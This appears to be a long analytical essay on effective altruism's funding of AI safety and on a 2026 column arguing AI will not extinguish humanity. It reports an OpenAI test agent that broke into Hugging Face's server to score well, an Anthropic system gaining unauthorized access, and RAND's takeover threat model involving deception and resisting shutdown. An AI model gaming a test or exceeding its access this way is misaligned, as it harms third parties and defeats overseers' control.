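Together these come to $248 billion, enough to cover Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for almost 300 years. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of the movement's harshest critics, expects effective altruists to get a lot of it. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the first effective altruists.

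It's too early to count the $248 billion as money for AI safety, let alone for longtermism. Anthropic does have links to the movement. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Pollard reports that some observers expect charities close to the movement to gain most from the new wealth. But Anthropic's 5,300 employees have causes of their own, and the company's gifts so far have been rather conventional. It has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, beginning with recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter, and $150 million for a program that places young workers in charities. When Amodei described the founders' pledge, he was worried about inequality and "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

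### Who decides

Hiltzik objected to rich people setting public priorities according to their own tastes. He doesn't seem to have aimed that objection at AI safety, but anyone who accepts it has good reason to apply it there. If AI could kill everyone, everyone has a stake in which dangers researchers study and which rules they recommend. A couple in San Francisco and their staff have made many of those choices, and Bankman-Fried made others with money that belonged to his customers.

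Longtermism makes it harder to hold such donors to account. If a charity's malaria nets don't work, people can count the deaths and complain. But a donor who gives for the benefit of what Hiltzik calls the limitless future may never find out that he was wrong. People who will live a thousand years from now can't complain, and if humanity survives the century, nobody will be able to tell whether a particular grant helped.

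The donors can answer that they are asking governments to take over the problem. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. If the campaign succeeds, officials who answer to voters will make more of the decisions. That is a better reply than most philanthropists could give Hiltzik, but it also means an AI company is paying to influence the laws that will govern it.

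Conflicts of interest are the more serious problem. A charity that hopes for a share of Anthropic's wealth has a reason to soften its criticism of the company. Moskovitz and Tuna have sensibly moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when the share price rises. Anthropic's founders can also give generously without losing power. Sataua explains that each could give away 98% of their shares and still help cast the 50.1% of shareholder votes they control together.

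The money bears out Hiltzik's complaint about donors. In some ways the case is worse than the ones he described, because AI-risk donations can affect the donors' own business interests, whereas Carnegie's libraries did not raise the price of steel. But the money does little to discredit longtermism, because the same few people would hold the same power if they cared only about the next ten years or funded the arts instead.

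### The 2026 attacks on the movement

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" mid-month. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called its ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the campaign to the administration's opposition to AI regulation, which it fears would help China and hurt a stock market that depends on AI companies. Attacking an unpopular philosophy is a way to discredit wider concern about AI before Congress acts on it.

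Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, made the case at greatest length. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), he called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims to know the future and to have the right to impose it. He is right that the movement's donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, but those donors are hardly the reason so many people are worried. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and few of them can have got the idea from Oxford philosophers. Public hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began.

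Other critics think the movement is much too friendly to the industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that people who put humanity first should take over. Jacobin accuses the movement of mainly funding its own members, through conferences, fellowships and think tanks. It also says AI safety no longer meets the movement's own tests for a good cause, because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe and because a field that includes a $1.5 trillion company is not short of money.

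The Future Fund's grants give some support to the charge of self-dealing, but the point about neglect is weaker. Investors value Anthropic for the products it sells, so its share price is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on safety. The lack of a complete plan isn't decisive either, since people fund cancer research without one.

Sankar and Williams make nearly opposite accusations, but both can be partly right because some effective altruists work at the AI companies and others campaign to restrain them, sometimes with money from the same donors. AlgorithmWatch takes a third position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The group says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to giving superintelligence most of the attention when existing systems urgently need regulation. Of these critics, it is probably the closest to Hiltzik, though he takes the long-term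 danger much less seriously.

None of this settles whether the danger is real. When a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, doctors have a reason to check the trial carefully, but the drug may still work. The history also makes it unlikely that rich donors invented the fear. Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, notes that in 2005 Bostrom founded an Oxford institute partly concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and that Toby Ord, who later helped MacAskill start effective altruism, was working with Bostrom by 2006. Crary thinks these ties to AI helped the movement raise money, which would mean that the worry came before the fortunes.

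Donors can still distort the evidence. If they mostly hire people who already fear AI, a survey of AI safety researchers will show widespread fear whether or not AI is dangerous. Agreement among those researchers should count for less than the same agreement among scientists who don't depend on the money.

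## How does Hiltzik answer the claim that AI could end humanity?

Hiltzik argues that AI is not about to kill everyone, and that the humans in charge were to blame for the accidents people cite as warnings. He wrote this in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a column syndicated on 8 October 2026, after a month in which the fear of extinction had spread from specialist circles to the evening news.

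### A month of warnings

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger then put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. His opinion carried weight because he leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research meant to make AI systems do what people intend (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

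Coxon's warning was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon, and thought this one differed in the size of its audience and the political mood. Hiltzik introduces Coxon as someone who left Anthropic after a few months, which makes him sound less experienced than he was. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's prediction as firmly as Hiltzik does, but notes that Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies and so could say what people there were thinking.

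At the end of September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported on a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". A few weeks earlier, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle that subject. A prospectus is weak evidence either way, because companies list every danger they can think of, knowing that investors may sue over one they left out.

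### Forecasts and prophecies

Hiltzik relies most on Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation known for its national security work. Vermeer said that people present predictions of extinction as quantitative forecasts, but that these predictions are "better understood as prophecies". He argued that they all include untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death.

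He has a point about the numbers. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting whether it rains on about ten of them. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% this way, since humanity can die out only once. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a similar complaint, that people who offer such odds are just reporting a "gut feeling".

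But Hiltzik's flat "no" is also a prediction, and it is no easier to test. Researchers can, however, measure AI's progress on some of the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. Axios lists several that would have to improve greatly, among them planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to switch it off.

Vermeer and his RAND colleagues did something like this in a 2025 report. They took three ways in which humanity might die out and asked what an AI would need to do to bring each of them about. Vermeer explained the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

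- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if every warhead went off, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
- **A pathogen** that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, enough to repopulate the planet. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.
- **Geoengineering**, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, could make the Earth uninhabitable if someone mass-produced industrial gases that trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide. Ordinary global warming would not.

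The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the means to keep running with nobody left to maintain it. Vermeer thought this would be hard to achieve, but he found it plausible that developers could build a system with all four, even by accident.

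Hiltzik fairly quotes the RAND team as acknowledging that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", but his addition that "they thought they probably should be" is unfair. The team found extinction possible but extremely difficult to cause, which is a reason to worry less, not to rule it out. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer opposes shutting down AI research but considers stronger safety measures and risk planning essential. Hiltzik's column does not convey that Vermeer, his main source, wants more of the work that the people raising the alarm are asking for.

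He also says that all three threats "require human action". That is true in that an AI without hands would need people to build or release things for it. But people can be tricked into acting, and a bank still needs protection from a swindler who gets a clerk to wire him money. RAND counted deceiving people among the abilities a dangerous AI would need, so human involvement was part of the threat it was studying.

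### Who was in control?

Hiltzik's central claim in the column is that AI systems remain "under their handlers' control", and that those handlers have encouraged bad behavior and "taken their eyes off the ball". This claim can be tested against a series of incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step.

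The first disclosure came on 21 July. Page (2026) recounts in *AI bots are busting loose* that OpenAI had been measuring how well an agent running on its models could hack. Newport writes in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the system tried to get a top score by breaking into the server of the company that held the answers. That company was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic later revealed that a hacking system of its own had gained unauthorized access to real systems.

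Hiltzik stresses that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would have prevented the break-in, to see what would happen. "Now they know," he writes. He blames other incidents on managers who left their systems running unattended. Page also questions how "rogue" the OpenAI agent was, since it seemed to be doing what its makers had designed it to do.

Both are right about who is to blame, but being responsible for something is different from controlling it. A driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake is responsible for whatever the car hits, even though he isn't controlling it as it rolls. OpenAI's staff chose to run a hacking test with the safeguards off. The agent cheated by going through another company's computers to get a good score, which defeats the purpose of a test. Hiltzik comes close to conceding this, because people who have taken their eyes off a system aren't controlling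 it at that moment.

His claim is more defensible if he means that people could control these systems by making the effort, and he cites researchers who think so. The evidence on current systems supports him. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. But Coxon and Hubinger were talking about systems that companies may build over the next several years. A careful engineer could have prevented a break-in in July 2026, but that doesn't settle whether people will be able to control those future systems, which is what the two sides disagree about.

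Hiltzik applies the same argument to AI's achievements as well as its accidents. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A mathematician who had used an OpenAI system while working on the problem essentially accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied it, but said it could not rule out that anonymized data from his team's use had helped improve its models. In a similar dispute, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his team had already found an enzyme pattern that Anthropic credited to its model Claude, and had revealed the work to Claude while using it. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier publication.

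These disputes are about credit, and the scientists may deserve more of it than they got, but the disputes have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If an AI can use a person's half-finished idea to complete a proof that had defeated mathematicians for generations, it might also be able to complete a half-finished idea for a weapon. Hiltzik's headline says only that AI won't extinguish humanity *on its own*, which leaves open the possibility that someone could do it with AI's help. Franzen, who is also unworried about extinction, says he fears people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people.

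### Does human error make AI safer?

Hiltzik takes some of his argument about blame from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has followed AI for more than 40 years. Mitchell complained that the field has always described computer processing in human terms such as "thinking" and "understanding". She wrote that accounts of the OpenAI incident continued this habit by describing rogue agents that escape from their cages and scheme together. She blamed the people "who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

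Other critics were saying much the same. In late September President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argued that such language misdirects public concern and hinders good laws, whether people use it to promise utopia or predict disaster. Hiltzik's own example is ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Even people who knew it was a machine credited it with human feelings.

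Removing the metaphors changes the picture, because "rogue" suggests that the agent had been loyal and then rebelled, which we need not suppose. But the plain description is still alarming: software that a company was testing broke into another company's server because that was a way to score well. Great harm doesn't require intent, and smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without any. Mitchell does not seem to think that better vocabulary removes the problem, since she called her essay *Misleading Metaphors and Real Risks*.

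Her complaint about unsafe testing is an argument for AI safety work. In 1986 the operators of a reactor at Chernobyl disabled safety systems to run a test, and the reactor exploded. Investigators blamed the operators, the reactor's design and its managers. Nobody concluded from the human errors that nuclear power needed less attention to safety. If OpenAI's staff could not keep a hacking test inside its boundaries, someone has to work out how to build better boundaries and check that companies use them, which is a large part of what AI safety researchers do.

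Hiltzik could reply that negligent companies need inspectors and lawsuits more than they need philosophers studying the goals of future machines. That would be a reasonable view about which safety work matters most, but it is hard to reconcile with another passage in his column, where he mocks politicians who "have fallen over each other" to propose laws restraining AI research and says it may be time to get a grip. If we should worry about the humans, laws that bind them seem like the obvious remedy.

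### Ploy or distraction?

Many critics went further than Hiltzik and accused AI companies of raising the alarm for profit. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observed that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Dario Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI. Stoller (2026) warned in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* against letting the companies decide how they are governed. Ball described the possibility of extinction in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* as a story imposed by the industry.

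Scott Alexander, a blogger whose readers include many effective altruists, answered such critics a week after Hiltzik's column appeared. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers three explanations for why companies talk about AI's dangers. They might do so to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to get rules that let only a few well-connected firms build AI. He thinks all three explanations are clearly false.

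His best evidence is a 2024 survey showing that people with nothing to sell are worried too. It covered 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Those estimates are far higher than the tiny chance that Olson attributed to computer scientists in 2023. The survey also helps answer the worry that donors have filled the field with people who already fear AI, because nobody had picked these researchers for their views on safety.

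The survey has limits. Disempowerment is broader than extinction, so some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but are no longer in control. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. And Vermeer's objection still applies when many experts are guessing, because experts in building AI have no track record of predicting the end of the world. But the survey does show that the fear is common outside the companies, which is all Alexander needs it to show.

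Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he already feared that competing firms would neglect safety in an arms race. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it.

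This refutes the idea that the industry invented the fear to sell products, but it doesn't show that the companies never benefit from it. As with Bankman-Fried and his altruism, someone can sincerely believe something and also find it useful. A chief executive who has feared an arms race since 2017 may still prefer rules that suit his own firm. The timing of Anthropic's fundraising does little to show that the companies do benefit from the fear, because investors had plenty of other reasons to buy.

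Most of Alexander's criticism doesn't apply to Hiltzik, who does not appear to accuse the companies of talking up extinction to sell software or shut out competitors. He shares only the complaint about distraction, in a milder form, writing that the warnings "in a sense" draw attention from the job losses and environmental damage that AI is causing now. This claim about the warnings' effect could be true even if everyone who issued them was sincere, so Amodei's opinions in 2013 are not evidence against it.

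Hiltzik offers no evidence that people care less about data centers once they have heard about extinction, and some who share his doubts disagree about the effect. Marcus believes that the constant focus on doomsday has made AI's present harms worse. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, is just as sure that AI will not exterminate anyone, but thinks the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. Merchant's guess seems at least as likely, because a voter who distrusts Anthropic for fear that its AI might kill her is unlikely to welcome its next data center.

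### From crypto to AI

Hiltzik does not appear to connect any of this with effective altruism or longtermism, although Amodei had described his fears about an arms race on the podcast of MacAskill's 80,000 Hours. Instead, since 2023 he has compared the excitement about AI with earlier investment fads, including cryptocurrency. In *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, Hiltzik (2025) wrote that the idea of AI advancing towards superhuman intelligence, and even becoming a threat to humanity, "came to a screeching halt" on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released its model GPT-5, which he called "a bust".

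AI progress resumed quickly. Within a year an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's server, and soon afterwards Hiltzik wrote about whether OpenAI deserved credit for a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Anthropic, whose shares should have suffered badly in a crash, went public at an enormous valuation. Hiltzik's standard complaint about crypto, that nobody could say what it was for, clearly doesn't apply to AI. His worry about job losses assumes that AI can do at least some of the work people are paid for.

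Hiltzik may be right about AI's finances. Newport thought the labs' uncertain finances were a bigger story in the summer of 2026 than rogue agents. Investors can lose heavily on a technology that works, as the American railroads showed when they transformed the country and repeatedly went bankrupt. But we would learn from a crash in AI shares how much investors had overpaid, and very little about what the systems could do.
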